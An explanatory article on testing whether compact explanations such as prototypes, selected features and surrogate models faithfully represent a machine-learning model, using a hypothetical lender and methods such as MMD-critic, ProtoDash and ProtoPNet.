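# Faithfulness of compact explanations: testing whether a few prototypes or features represent a model's behaviour

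## What a compact explanation claims and what it can leave out

A compact explanation describes a machine-learning model, or one of its decisions, using only a few items, such as typical examples, features or a short rule. People want these explanations because most models in use are far too big to read. But a compact explanation always leaves things out, and the reader usually can't tell from the explanation alone what is missing.

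A hypothetical lender uses a model that reads forty entries on every loan application and then approves or refuses it. A new manager asks what the model looks for and gets a sheet describing six approved customers, introduced as typical, including a nurse with a steady salary and a small car loan and a plumber with a long account history. A colleague who asks the same question gets one line, "income, debt, years employed". Either answer could be honest and useful, but they support different conclusions, and it is easy to draw the wrong ones.

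### Prototypes, selected features and stand-in models

The six customers are prototypes. A prototype is an example, or part of one, that someone presents as typical of the data or of what the model responds to, and the two can differ. *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (Poché, Hervier and Bakkay, 2023) describes methods that pick prototypes from the data alone, methods that also use the model's outputs or its internal representation of each example, and models that learn their own prototypes in training and classify new cases by comparison with them. If the lender's analyst grouped all the approved customers and picked six from the centre of the group, the model would affect the choice only by determining who was approved. Two models that approve much the same people on different grounds would therefore yield much the same six prototypes.

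"Income, debt, years employed" is a list of selected features, or inputs judged to matter to the decision. Some lists also include weights or directions, but this one doesn't, so the reader has to guess that more income helps and more debt hurts.

A lender can also explain a complex model with a stand-in, which much of the literature calls a surrogate. This is a simple model trained to imitate the complex one. It might be a rule such as "approve if income is above 40,000 and debt is below 10,000".

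In *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2019) match these forms to three people involved in a bank's lending. A loan officer checking one approval looks at similar customers whom the model also approved. A refused applicant gets a few factors that he could change before applying again. An executive, who mainly wants to know whether the model is reasonable overall, gets a stand-in. The first two explanations are local, which means they concern a single decision, and the third is global, which means it concerns the whole model.

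Explanations are kept short mostly for the reader's sake. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, cites the old finding that people can handle seven items at once, give or take two. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez (2020), in *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability*, count the examples in an explanation and treat a lower count as simpler. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) interprets the US rule on notices to refused credit applicants in its *Comment for 1002.9*, which sets no fixed number of reasons but states that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. None of this shows how many of its forty inputs the model depends on. For prototype-based models, the survey *This looks like what?* (2025) lists the right number of prototypes as an open problem, because using more improves prediction but makes the explanation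 harder to read.

### Four claims

A reader can take at least four different claims from a compact explanation:

1. These items represent the data.
2. These items are sufficient for the decision.
3. These items are necessary for the decision.
4. This simple model imitates the full one.

The claim to represent the data is about customers, and one can test it by coverage, which is the share of the data, or of each group in it, that the items represent acceptably by some stated measure. Six customers might cover the approved pile very well and still predict the next decision poorly. An applicant who looks just like the nurse may be refused because of a default last spring that the sheet doesn't mention. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez likewise distinguish understanding how a model will behave from understanding the process that generated its data.

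Sufficiency and necessity concern the model's decision. A set of items is sufficient if it fixes the model's output whatever the remaining items are. A sufficient set of features is a minimal sufficient reason if removing any feature makes it insufficient. An item is necessary if changing it alters the output.

Features can be sufficient for a decision without being necessary. Suppose the lender's model approves anyone who has an income above 40,000, debt below 10,000 and at least three years in work, and also approves anyone with a guarantor. An applicant earns 55,000, owes 2,000, has worked for six years and has a guarantor. Her income, debt and years employed are together sufficient, because nothing else on the form can lead to a refusal while those three stay fixed. None of them is necessary, because her guarantor would still get her the loan even if, for example, her income were zero.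 "Income, debt, years employed" is therefore a correct account of what was enough for approval, but not of what she couldn't have done without. If she had no guarantor, each of the three would be necessary and none would be sufficient alone.

Real models rarely reduce to two clean routes, so researchers use graded versions of sufficiency and necessity. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) calls a set of features sufficient if the model's average output stays within a tolerance ε of the original output when those features keep the applicant's values and all the others are drawn at random from a reference distribution. The set is necessary if randomising its features and keeping the rest fixed brings the average output within ε of the model's average over the reference distribution. This requires more than a changed output, because the listed features have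 to account for nearly everything that set this applicant apart. The paper also makes the general point behind the guarantor example, that a small set can be sufficient without being necessary whenever the features outside it matter too.

Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, define both over many cases at once. For a condition c and an outcome y,

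probability of sufficiency = P(model gives y | c holds)

probability of necessity = P(c holds | model gives y)

Watson and colleagues compare the probabilities of sufficiency and necessity to precision and recall. Suppose the lender has 1,000 applications and 600 approvals, and 400 applicants meet the three conditions on income, debt and employment. All 400 are approved, so the probability of sufficiency is 1. The probability of necessity is 400/600, or about 0.67, because the other 200 approvals came through guarantors. This sense of "necessary" is looser than the one above, because it measures the share of approvals that the conditions account for, without changing any applicant's form. Both probabilities also depend on the distribution of cases used to compute them, which Watson and colleagues call the context. The context could be every other applicant, or only copies of one applicant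 with an entry or two changed. If it includes only people without guarantors, the probability of necessity rises to 1, even though the model hasn't changed.

### Fidelity

The claim that a simple model imitates the full one has its own measure. Fidelity is the share of cases in which the explanation, used as a predictor, gives the same output as the model:

fidelity = mean over x of 1[explanation(x) = model(x)]

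The term 1[…] equals 1 when the two outputs agree and 0 when they don't. If the stand-in matches the lender's model on 930 of 1,000 applications, its fidelity is 0.93. When the output is a number or a probability, researchers often average a loss instead, as *ExplainReduce* (2025) does. A lower "fidelity" is then better, so it helps to check which convention a reported figure uses.

The formula does not specify which inputs x to average over, and that choice can determine the result. The obvious candidates are past applications that were not used to fit the stand-in. Suppose the lender's model refuses 95 of every 100 applicants. A stand-in that refuses everyone then has a fidelity of 0.95 overall, but zero on the applicants the model approved. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, describes computing fidelity separately for each class in unbalanced data like this. For a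 stand-in that explains only one decision, the average is usually taken over real or synthetic inputs close to the one being explained. Synthetic inputs can describe impossible applicants, such as a 20-year-old with thirty years of employment, and agreement on those matters little.

Some compact explanations have no fidelity to measure because they make no predictions. The feature list "income, debt, years employed" gives no output for a new applicant. Prototypes can make predictions if each new case gets the label of its nearest prototype. But all six customers on the manager's sheet are approved, so that rule would approve everybody. The sheet would also need some refused customers or a cut-off distance.

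High fidelity also doesn't show how the model gets its answers. Rudin's example is a model that uses age and criminal history, but not race, to predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Because race correlates with both inputs, a stand-in that predicts arrest from race could match the model's outputs fairly well even though the model never uses race. Rudin thinks something like this went wrong when the news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race to the scores of COMPAS, a commercial tool of this kind, and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) therefore separately measures agreement on outputs, on which inputs drive them, and on internal mechanisms.

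A stand-in can be faithful to a model and still be wrong about borrowers. Eshbaugh (2025) points out in *Faithful to What?* that fidelity compares a stand-in with the learned model, not with the pattern in the world that the model was supposed to learn. An executive who uses the stand-in to learn who repays loans is therefore concluding more than it can support.

### Faithful and plausible

The fact that an explanation such as "income, debt, years employed" sounds right is very weak evidence that it describes the model, because most people would have guessed the same features before anyone built it. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. They think the worst case may be an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful, for instance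 when a judge takes it for the model's actual reasoning about a defendant.

People's ratings of explanations measure plausibility, not faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that even an explanation that helps users make better decisions may not be faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words in a text when the model is correct and random punctuation when the model is wrong. Users learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and their performance improves, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works.

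*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) gives the standard reason why researchers test explanations by proxy. Nobody can observe a model's decision process directly and compare it with the explanation, so researchers use proxies that rest on different assumptions. Sufficiency, necessity and fidelity are such proxies, and a good result on one is evidence only for the property it measures.

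A compact explanation can't be perfectly faithful. Rudin argues that if an explanation matched the model everywhere, it could replace the model. She concludes that people should use simple, readable models in high-stakes settings, because an explanation that matches the model 90% of the time is wrong about the other 10%, and the reader doesn't know which cases those are. Jacovi and Goldberg also accept that perfect faithfulness is unattainable, but they propose measuring degrees of faithfulness for particular tasks and regions of the input. They add that the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" also needs to be checked.

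Rudin's remedy comes too late for a model already in use, but her arithmetic still matters. An explanation that is wrong about one applicant in ten is a rough guide to everyone if the errors fall at random. But if that tenth consists mostly of one kind of applicant, the explanation is wrong about those people, and the average error rate won't show it.

### How something stays hidden

The examples can leave out a group. If none of the six customers is self-employed, the manager can't learn from the sheet how the model treats self-employed people. The Alan Turing Institute's *Prototype and Criticism Models* suggests checking hiring data for prototypes that systematically exclude some demographic groups. It also notes that the choice of prototypes depends heavily on the distance measure. If that measure ignores type of employment, a salaried nurse may count as a good prototype for a self-employed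 applicant. A partial remedy is to show criticisms, which are real examples that the prototypes represent badly.

An explanation that lists factors can leave one out. The CFPB's comment requires lenders to give refused applicants reasons that accurately describe the factors they scored and include every principal one. In *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), the bureau added that after-the-fact explanations only approximate a model and that lenders must be able to validate them. It withdrew that circular in May 2025, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis's *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining*.

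Even a complete list of factor names can hide how each factor counts. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, imagine two applicants who differ only in their protected group, such as race or sex. The model approves both, but it penalises one more heavily for debt and rewards the other more for income. A list of names alone would be "income, debt" for both. Some omissions are deliberate, and presenting an explanation that makes an unfair model look fair is called fairwashing.

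The reader can also misinterpret how the model uses an item. Poché and colleagues describe two objects that are both red and round. A person may assume that the colour makes them similar while the model matches them on shape. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021) raises the same doubt about ProtoPNet, an image classifier that compares patches of a picture with learned prototypes. Its explanations make sense only if patches that the network scores as similar also look similar to a human. On the lender's list, "years employed" suggests reliability to most readers, but the model may be using it as a rough measure of age. The CFPB's comment doesn't prevent such misreadings, since a lender may write "length of residence" without explaining how or why it counted against the applicant.

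### The order of the checks

The checks start with prototypes, because testing whether a few examples cover the data takes only the examples, the data and a measure of similarity. Testing whether the prototypes account for a decision is a separate check that requires the model. The next checks cover features, starting with a model's inputs, then the factors that a language model names for its own decision, and then small sets of internal features. Testing internal features requires access to the model's activations. The remaining checks apply to every kind of compact explanation: measuring fidelity group by group, planting a known bias to see whether it shows up in the explanation, and judging examples or explanations that an interested party chose.

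## Checking whether a few prototypes cover the data

The six customers on the manager's sheet may represent the approved customers badly, whatever the model does. Suppose the lender has approved 1,000 people, 950 with salaries and 50 self-employed. The method used to pick the six largely determines whether they include a self-employed customer, and the common methods treat small groups quite differently.

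### K-medoids and set cover

K-medoids picks k real examples so that the distances from every example to its nearest prototype add up to as little as possible. Karolczak and Stefanowski (2026), in *Alike Parts*, write the sum as

f(P) = sum over all x of the smallest d(x, p) among the prototypes p in P

where P is the set of prototypes and d is the distance. Trying every possible set takes too long, so programs usually build the set greedily, each time adding the example that lowers the sum most.

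Choosing each prototype to lower the sum of distances as much as possible favours groups that are large or very unlike the rest. Suppose the set already has one salaried customer. Adding a second would bring the 950 salaried customers closer to a prototype by an average of s, which lowers the sum by 950 × s. Adding a self-employed customer instead would bring the 50 self-employed customers closer by an average of D, which lowers it by 50 × D. So the self-employed customer comes next only if D is more than 19 times s.

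*Prototype selection for interpretable classification* (Bien and Tibshirani, 2011) starts from the set cover problem, which here means finding the fewest prototypes that leave every example within a fixed radius of at least one of them. The paper extends this to data with classes, such as approved and refused. The best set of prototypes then has the lowest total of three terms: the number of examples with no prototype of their own class within the radius, the number of times an example falls within the radius of a prototype of another class, and a small penalty for each prototype, usually 1/n for n examples.

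Because the penalty for adding a prototype is so small, a prototype that covers even one more approved customer is worth adding, as long as no refused applicants fall inside its ball. The number of prototypes a group gets therefore depends more on how varied its members are than on how many there are. Bien and Tibshirani ran the method on 7,291 images of handwritten digits, with roughly as many 0s as 1s, and it picked many more 0s than 1s as prototypes because people write 0 in more ways.

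Set cover can still skip a group. If a ball would contain 10 uncovered self-employed customers and 12 refused applicants, adding that prototype makes the total worse, so the 10 stay uncovered. Those 10 customers were approved but closely resemble refused applicants, and a manager would probably want to see them most. The greedy version adds the prototype with the largest net gain first, so stopping at six can also leave out a small group that a longer list would include.

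### MMD-critic and the two-group example

MMD-critic, which Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016) introduced in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, compares the distribution of the prototypes with the distribution of the data. It needs a kernel k(x, y), a similarity score that is high for similar examples and close to 0 for very different ones. For n examples x and m prototypes z, the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is

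MMD² = (1/m²) Σ k(z_i, z_j) − (2/mn) Σ k(z_i, x_j) + (1/n²) Σ k(x_i, x_j)

where each sum runs over all pairs. The first term is the average similarity among the prototypes, and the middle term is twice the average similarity between prototypes and data. The last term is the average similarity within the data, which no choice of prototypes can change. A set therefore scores well if its members resemble many examples without duplicating one another. The algorithm starts with no prototypes, tries every example, keeps the one that gives the lowest MMD², and repeats until it has m of them.

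Jitkrittum (2017), in slides on the paper with the same title, gives the conditions under which this greedy search is guaranteed to achieve at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible score. One condition is that the similarity between any two different examples is at most about 1/n³ of an example's similarity to itself. For 1,000 customers that is about a billionth, so a kernel under which some customers are similar to others won't satisfy it. Greedy search may still work well, but the guarantee gives little reason to trust it here.

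The lender's two groups show what minimising MMD² does to a minority. Take a kernel equal to 1 for two customers in the same group and 0 for two customers in different groups, and let q be the share of prototypes who are self-employed. The formula then reduces to

MMD² = (0.95 − (1 − q))² + (0.05 − q)² = 2(0.05 − q)²

With no self-employed prototype, q is 0 and MMD² is 0.005, however many salaried customers are in the set. Including one self-employed customer among m prototypes makes q equal to 1/m. This lowers MMD² only if 1/m is closer to 0.05 than 0 is, so 1/m must be below 0.10 and m above 10. At m = 10, the two options tie. A set of six prototypes will therefore always leave out the self-employed, and the first self-employed customer will be added as the eleventh prototype.

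When the data splits into two groups, the smaller one, with a share p of the data, gets its first prototype only when there are more than 1/(2p) prototypes. With six prototypes, a minority that makes up less than a twelfth of the data gets none. The threshold can be lower when there are many groups, because every prototype has to come from some group. If the customers split into twenty groups of 5% each, the six prototypes would come from six different groups.

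This kernel is idealised, since real kernels fall off gradually with distance and people in the same group differ from one another. Suppose the average similarity is a between two salaried customers, b between two self-employed customers, and still 0 across the groups. The same comparison then gives a threshold of a / (p(a + b)), which is again 1/(2p) if a and b are equal. But if the self-employed are a more mixed group, with b at 0.2 and a at 0.6, the threshold rises from 10 to 15. A small group that is also varied therefore gets a prototype later, although one prototype will represent it less well.

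Weighting the prototypes can remove the threshold. ProtoDash (Gurumoorthy, Dhurandhar and Cecchi, 2017) gives each prototype a weight of zero or more. At each step, it adds the example from the region that the current weighted set underrepresents most, then recalculates all the weights. In the two-group example, it first picks a salaried customer, with a weight of 0.95. Another salaried customer would add nothing, so it next picks a self-employed one, with a weight of 0.05, and MMD² drops to 0 with two prototypes.

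The reader has to see those weights, because otherwise a group that makes up 5% of the customers looks like half of them. Gurumoorthy and colleagues also treat the least-weighted examples as criticisms, so the self-employed customer could appear on the sheet as an exception. With a more realistic kernel, differences among the salaried customers can still determine which prototypes are chosen first.

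### Criticisms

MMD-critic finds its criticisms with a witness function, which measures how far the prototypes misrepresent the data around a given point:

witness(x) = average of k(x, x_i) over the data − average of k(x, z_j) over the prototypes

A positive value means the prototypes under-represent the area around x, and a negative value means they over-represent it. If all six prototypes are salaried, the witness value is 0.05 − 0 = +0.05 for every self-employed customer and 0.95 − 1 = −0.05 for every salaried one.

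The algorithm selects criticisms by the size of the witness value and ignores its sign. It also adds a term, the logarithm of the determinant of the criticisms' similarity matrix, which favours criticisms that differ from one another. In the example, both groups tie at 0.05, and the added term forces two criticisms to come from different groups. The sheet therefore lists one self-employed and one salaried customer as criticisms. Only the sign of the witness value shows which group has no prototype, so the sheet should include it.

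Criticisms can miss small groups too. If no prototype resembles a group and the kernel never exceeds 1, the group's witness value can't be larger than its share of the data, so a group that makes up 0.5% of the data reaches 0.005 at most. A slightly uneven choice of prototypes within the salaried majority can easily produce larger values, and the criticisms will then come from the majority.

There is little evidence that criticisms help readers. In Kim and colleagues' pilot study, as reproduced in Jitkrittum's slides, four men looked at groups of animal pictures, such as red foxes and kit foxes, and assigned a new picture to one of six groups. They were right 87.5% of the time with prototypes and criticisms, 75% with prototypes alone, 55% with randomly chosen pictures and 56% with a much larger collection. They were fastest with prototypes alone, taking 1.04 minutes per question, compared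 with 1.37 when they also had criticisms. With four participants and standard deviations of 20 and 41 percentage points, the difference between 87.5% and 75% could easily be due to chance.

The study also had no condition with randomly chosen criticisms, and one NIPS reviewer (2016) suggested that those might have helped just as much. Another reviewer thought the criticism step amounted to picking outliers and objected that the paper did not compare it with any existing method for finding them.

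The 2017 paper *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* gives some reason to take these objections seriously. In its comparison, MMD-critic scored 53.18 with prototypes only and 50.64 with criticisms included. The best-scoring method, at 57.06, chose examples using an image classifier's own behaviour. The prototypes were images the classifier still got right after ten small steps of deliberate distortion, and the criticisms were images it got wrong after one step.

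*Case-based Explainability for Random Forest* (2024) reports higher outlier scores for criticisms than for prototypes, most clearly on diabetes, blood-alcohol and German credit data. This is expected if criticisms are unusual cases. But a manager who wants to know about the self-employed needs an ordinary self-employed customer, and an outlier may be unusual in a way unrelated to self-employment.

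### Checking a set of prototypes

Anyone with the data can check a set of prototypes without knowing the selection method. The easiest check is to count the prototypes in each group and compare the count with the group's share of the data. Salaried customers make up 95% of the lender's approvals and have six prototypes on its sheet, while self-employed customers make up 5% and have none. This omission is weak evidence of bad faith, since a random sample of six would miss the self-employed about 74% of the time. *Understanding collections of related datasets using dependent MMD coresets* points out that, in general, random sampling doesn't guarantee an example close to any given case. Still, the sheet has no direct information on self-employed customers.

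A count above zero can also be misleading. The one self-employed person on a sheet might be a consultant with a single client and a regular monthly payment, who looks almost exactly like an employee. The next check is to measure the distance from each customer to the nearest prototype and plot the distances separately for each group. Suppose the average is 1.0 for salaried customers and 4.0 for self-employed ones. The overall average is only 1.15, which looks fine. If a distance of 2 or less counts as acceptable, coverage might be 98% for salaried customers and 10% for self-employed ones, but still almost 94% overall.

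The plot, like the prototypes, depends on the distance measure. For example, differences in income in pounds will outweigh differences in years unless the analyst rescales them. Repeating the plot with a second reasonable measure is a useful check. If the gap between the groups appears under only one measure, the analyst has to decide which differences matter for lending, which can't be determined from the data.

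Coverage also holds only for the data it was measured on. If the lender began advertising to self-employed people this spring, prototypes of last year's customers may cover those customers very well but this year's badly. *What is different between these datasets?* (Babbar, Guo and Rudin, 2024) uses prototypes to show which kinds of example are rarer in one dataset than in another. The lender could compare the two years this way.

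The third check is to raise the number of prototypes and see which kinds of customer appear. If the seventh to the twentieth are all variations on the first six, the short list was a fair summary, at least by that method's standard. In the two-group example, a new kind of customer, the self-employed, first appears at number eleven. A common rule for choosing the number of prototypes is to plot MMD² against it and stop where the curve flattens. Following that rule here would mean stopping long before the self-employed appear, because MMD² stays at 0.005 from one prototype to ten and only then starts to fall.

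The next step is to read the criticisms along with their signs. Several positive criticisms that share a trait, such as irregular income, suggest that the prototypes miss a group, even if nobody recorded who is self-employed. The criticisms have to be recalculated whenever the number of prototypes changes. With eleven prototypes, one of whom is self-employed, that group makes up 9% of the prototypes and 5% of the data, so its witness value changes from +0.05 to about −0.04.

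The last check measures the fidelity to the model of a nearest-prototype classifier, which gives each new case the model's decision for its nearest prototype. Karolczak and Stefanowski calculated this fidelity on six datasets for random forests, which combine many decision trees. They counted two cases as closer the more often the trees send them to the same end point. The table gives their results for three standard greedy methods for picking prototypes, next to the best of three simple stand-in models (naive Bayes, logistic regression and a decision tree).

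| Dataset | A-PETE | G-KM | SM-A | Best simple stand-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple quality | 0.787 | 0.932 | 0.787 | 0.833 |
| Australian rain | 0.930 | 0.956 | 0.893 | 0.932 |
| Breast cancer | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.947 |
| Diabetes | 0.903 | 0.909 | 0.883 | 0.890 |
| Passenger satisfaction | 0.962 | 0.952 | 0.942 | 0.913 |
| Wine quality | 0.760 | 0.798 | 0.769 | 0.705 |

G-KM, which picks the same number of prototypes for each class, beat the best simple stand-in on every dataset. SM-A picks whichever prototype helps most overall, and A-PETE works in much the same way but determines automatically when to stop.

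Karolczak and Stefanowski also tried adding a term that encourages prototypes with different important features. It raised the best result on wine quality to 0.867, but one version of the term lowered SM-A's result on apple quality to 0.611. All these figures are best cases, because they come from the settings that gave the highest fidelity on the test data. Their earlier paper, *This part looks alike this* (2025), measured the accuracy of the prototypes' predictions, not fidelity, so its lower figures (0.785 for G-KM on apple quality, for example) are not comparable.

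A set of prototypes can have high fidelity without covering the data. If the model gives self-employed applicants the same predictions as the salaried applicants nearest to them, a set with no self-employed prototypes can have a fidelity of 1. Overall fidelity is also an average, so it can be high even when the set is always wrong on a small group.

### Proportional and guaranteed representation

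Minimising MMD² tends to represent groups roughly in proportion to their size, so with six prototypes, a group that makes up 5% of the data has a share of only 0.3 of a prototype. Researchers in fair summarisation look for ways to guarantee prototypes for small groups. One starting point is k-center, which chooses k prototypes to minimise the largest distance from any example to its nearest prototype, so even a tiny group affects the choice if it is far from the other data. Fair k-center also fixes the number of prototypes for each group, for example five for salaried customers and one for the self-employed.

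The guarantee makes the sheet reflect proportions less accurately. With one self-employed customer among six, q is about 0.167 and MMD² rises from 0.005 to about 0.027, so the sheet is more than five times worse by MMD-critic's own measure. A manager who assumes the six have the same proportions as the customer base would think that one in six customers is self-employed.

This sheet is still better for the manager's purpose, provided that it states each group's share of approvals. She can use those shares to correct for the sheet's proportions, but if a sheet left out a group entirely, she wouldn't know to account for it. Proportional representation makes more sense for someone who will use the prototypes as a small substitute for the data, because averages calculated from them will be closer to the real ones.

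Quotas require someone to list the groups in advance and record who belongs to each. A quota for self-employed people doesn't ensure that the prototypes represent those who recently arrived in the country. A consultant who looks like an employee can also fill that quota, so the plot of distances by group is still necessary. K-center without quotas needs no list of groups, but it is very sensitive to errors. It may select a customer as a prototype because someone typed three extra zeros in their income.

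### Prototypes of the data and prototypes of the model

Even a set of prototypes that covers every group may reveal little about how the model decides. In the lender's model, having a guarantor is enough for approval, but that is only one of the form's forty entries. A distance that counts all forty equally will place two otherwise similar customers close together even if the model approved them for different reasons. Six well-spread prototypes may therefore include nobody who needed a guarantor to be approved.

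Poché and colleagues report that most methods for selecting prototypes don't use the model, and that distances between raw inputs describe the data more than how the model works. One remedy is to measure distance inside the model. For a neural network, this could mean comparing two examples' values in the last hidden layer. For random forests, Karolczak and Stefanowski used a tree-based distance that serves a similar purpose.

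An experiment by Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez illustrates how prototypes of the data can conflict with a model's outputs. They trained a network to recognise rotated handwritten digits, picked six prototypes per digit by each of three methods, and measured how far the network's outputs on those prototypes were from the digit they were meant to explain. The average loss was 0.04 for k-medoids, 0.30 for MMD and 0.70 for ProtoDash. Diversity rose in the same order, from 8.81 to 9.59 to 11.01. The k-medoids examples of a 4 suggested that an open top is a distinctive feature, although the network also recognises 4s with closed tops. ProtoDash selected more varied digits, including some that suggested the network might confuse 4 with 5. Neither set is simply better, because k-medoids shows the digits the network classifies most confidently but misses some of the variety in people's handwriting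 that ProtoDash captures.

*Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* (Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, 2023) presents prototypical concept-based explanations (PCX), a method that looks for typical ways a network reaches a decision. For each training image of one class, PCX calculates how much every neuron in a chosen layer contributed to the network's prediction. Each neuron stands for a concept, such as feathers or the colour red, so each image becomes a list of concept contributions. PCX then fits a Gaussian mixture, a set of overlapping clusters, to these lists. The centre of each cluster is a prototype, and the reader sees the training image closest to it and the concepts that contributed most.

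The features a network relies on can differ sharply from what the pictures suggest. Dreyer and colleagues found that the most characteristic concept of a network's "carton" prototype was a grey Chinese watermark covering the whole image, although a typical photo from the class shows a box and most people would assume that the network recognises boxes. They also found a cluster of cartons with cats inside, where the network used the cat's features as evidence for a carton. With few prototypes, this cluster appeared only as a group of outliers, but it got its own prototype when they raised the number. For "Windsor tie", one relevant concept was blur, because many training images had low resolution, so the network labelled an unrelated blurry photo as a tie.

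To test whether such prototypes separate different kinds of decision, Dreyer and colleagues took eight related animal classes at a time, gave each class one prototype, and assigned new predictions to the prototype that fitted best. Depending on the network, 56% to 71% of predictions were assigned to the right class's prototype when the prototypes used contributions, against 25% to 42% when they used only how active each neuron was. Guessing would give 12.5%. Even in the best result, more than a quarter of predictions were assigned to the wrong prototype. Dreyer and colleagues call this score coverage, but it measures correct assignment rather than the share of the data that lies close to a prototype.

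PCX needs access to the inside of the network, and a person still has to look at example images and decide what a neuron responds to. Dreyer and colleagues note that their estimate of each cluster's spread becomes unstable when there are few data points, and that prototypes vary more between subsets of the data as the number of prototypes grows. Adding prototypes until a rare kind of decision gets its own therefore makes it more likely that some of the new ones are accidents of the sample. Refitting on several random subsets helps to identify these, since a prototype that keeps coming back is less likely to be one.

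## Checking whether the prototypes shown account for the decision

Prototypes that summarise a dataset, such as the lender's six customers, usually play no part in the model's calculations. Prototype networks do use their prototypes to make decisions. ProtoPNet, for example, adds up a picture's similarities to its prototypes to get its answer, which makes them better candidates for explaining its decisions. But ProtoPNet usually has ten prototypes per class, or 2,000 for a dataset of 200 bird species, and a user sees only about ten of them for each picture. Those ten may not be enough to determine the decision, and the pictures that represent them may suggest something different from what the network responds to.

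### How ProtoPNet classifies a picture

Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, describe the calculation, which has four steps:

1. An encoder, which is an ordinary image-recognition network without its final layer, turns the picture into a grid of vectors (lists of numbers), often 7 by 7. Each vector describes roughly one patch of the picture.
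2. The network compares every patch with every prototype, which is a vector of the same length. If d is the distance between the two, their similarity is log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε)), where ε is a tiny constant.
3. For each prototype, the network keeps only the highest similarity to any patch. This number is the prototype's activation.
4. Each class gets a score, which is a weighted sum of all the activations, and the class with the highest score wins.

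Similarity drops steeply with distance. If ε is 0.0001, a patch identical to the prototype has a similarity of 9.2, a patch at distance 1 has 0.7, and a patch at distance 3 has 0.1. Similarity never reaches zero, so nearly every prototype has some small effect on the scores, and 2,000 of these effects can add up.

At the start of training, each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own class and −0.5 for every other class. Training pulls the patches of a class towards that class's prototypes and pushes them away from the others. It then moves each prototype onto the nearest patch from a training picture of the same class, so ProtoPNet can show a real photograph for every prototype. The user sees the prototypes with the highest activations, each next to the patch it matched.

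### Two penguins with the same explanation

*Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example of how this display can mislead. A network with five prototypes has to tell emperor penguins from royal penguins. The table lists its weights and the activations for two photos.

| Prototype | Emperor weight | Royal weight | Photo 1 | Photo 2 |
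|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Emperor yellow neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Black back, white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Royal beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Royal yellow crests | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |

For photo 1, the emperor score is 10×1 + 10×3 + 7×1 = 47 and the royal score is 5×1 + 10×8 + 15×2 = 115, so the network answers "royal penguin". For photo 2, the royal score is still 115, but the emperor score is 10×6 + 10×7 + 7×1 = 137, so the network answers "emperor penguin". A display of the top prototype shows the same thing for both photos, a royal beak with an activation of 8. This seems like a good reason for the first answer, but it applies equally to photo 2, where the network gave the opposite answer.

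Adding the second prototype helps only if the display includes the activations. The second prototype is the emperor's neck patch in both photos, so two lists of names would still be identical, but its activation is 3 in one photo and 7 in the other.

When the activations are shown, two prototypes are enough to determine the model's decision on photo 1. The list is ordered from highest activation to lowest, so every prototype missing from it has an activation of at most 3. The worst case for the royal penguin is that the emperor beak and the black back both have activations of 3 while the crests have 0. The emperor score is then 30 + 30 + 21 = 81 and the royal score is 15 + 80 = 95, so "royal penguin" still wins. If the list had only the royal beak, the other activations could all be as high as 8, and the emperor could win by 216 to 120.

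A typical feature of emperor penguins belongs in the explanation of "royal penguin" because the feature's low activation limits how much evidence there can be for an emperor penguin.

### How many prototypes a guarantee needs

Soria and colleagues call a list like this an abductive latent explanation. "Latent" refers to the network's internal representation of the picture, and "abductive" here means that the explanation is sufficient for the decision. If E is a set of statements about that representation and c is the class that the network chose, E is an abductive latent explanation when

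for every input x: if E is true of x, then model(x) = c

A minimal one is the counterpart of a minimal sufficient reason, which for a picture would list pixels.

The simplest way to find such an explanation is the top-k algorithm. It starts with the most active prototype and assumes that every unlisted prototype has an activation between 0 and the lowest activation on the list. For each rival class, it then computes the worst case, in which unlisted prototypes with a higher weight for the rival get the maximum activation and those with a higher weight for the chosen class get 0. If the chosen class still beats every rival, the algorithm stops. Otherwise, it adds the next most active prototype and repeats the check.

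A second algorithm also uses the distances between prototypes. By the triangle inequality, for a patch z and two prototypes p and q,

|d(z, p) − d(p, q)| ≤ d(z, q) ≤ d(z, p) + d(p, q)

Suppose a patch is at distance 1 from the royal beak, and the royal beak is at distance 5 from the emperor beak. The patch must then be between 4 and 6 from the emperor beak, so their similarity is between about 0.03 and 0.06. This one measured distance rules out a strong match between that patch and the emperor beak. Another patch could still match it strongly, so this algorithm adds pairs of a patch and a prototype until the decision is certain, and then removes any pair that isn't needed to keep it certain.

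Soria and colleagues trained one ProtoPNet on each of seven datasets. The table shows how many prototypes the top-k algorithm needed, on average, to guarantee a decision.

| Dataset | Prototypes at ten per class | All decisions | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100 | 8.8 | 8.8 | none sampled |
| Stanford Cars | 1,960 | 24.9 | 12.3 | 140.6 |
| CIFAR-10 (ten kinds of object) | 100 | 41.4 | 36.9 | 61.9 |
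| Oxford Pets | 370 | 77.7 | 67.9 | 122.8 |
| CUB200 (birds) | 2,000 | 239.3 | 217.0 | 352.0 |
| Oxford Flowers | 1,020 | 287.7 | 193.6 | 525.5 |
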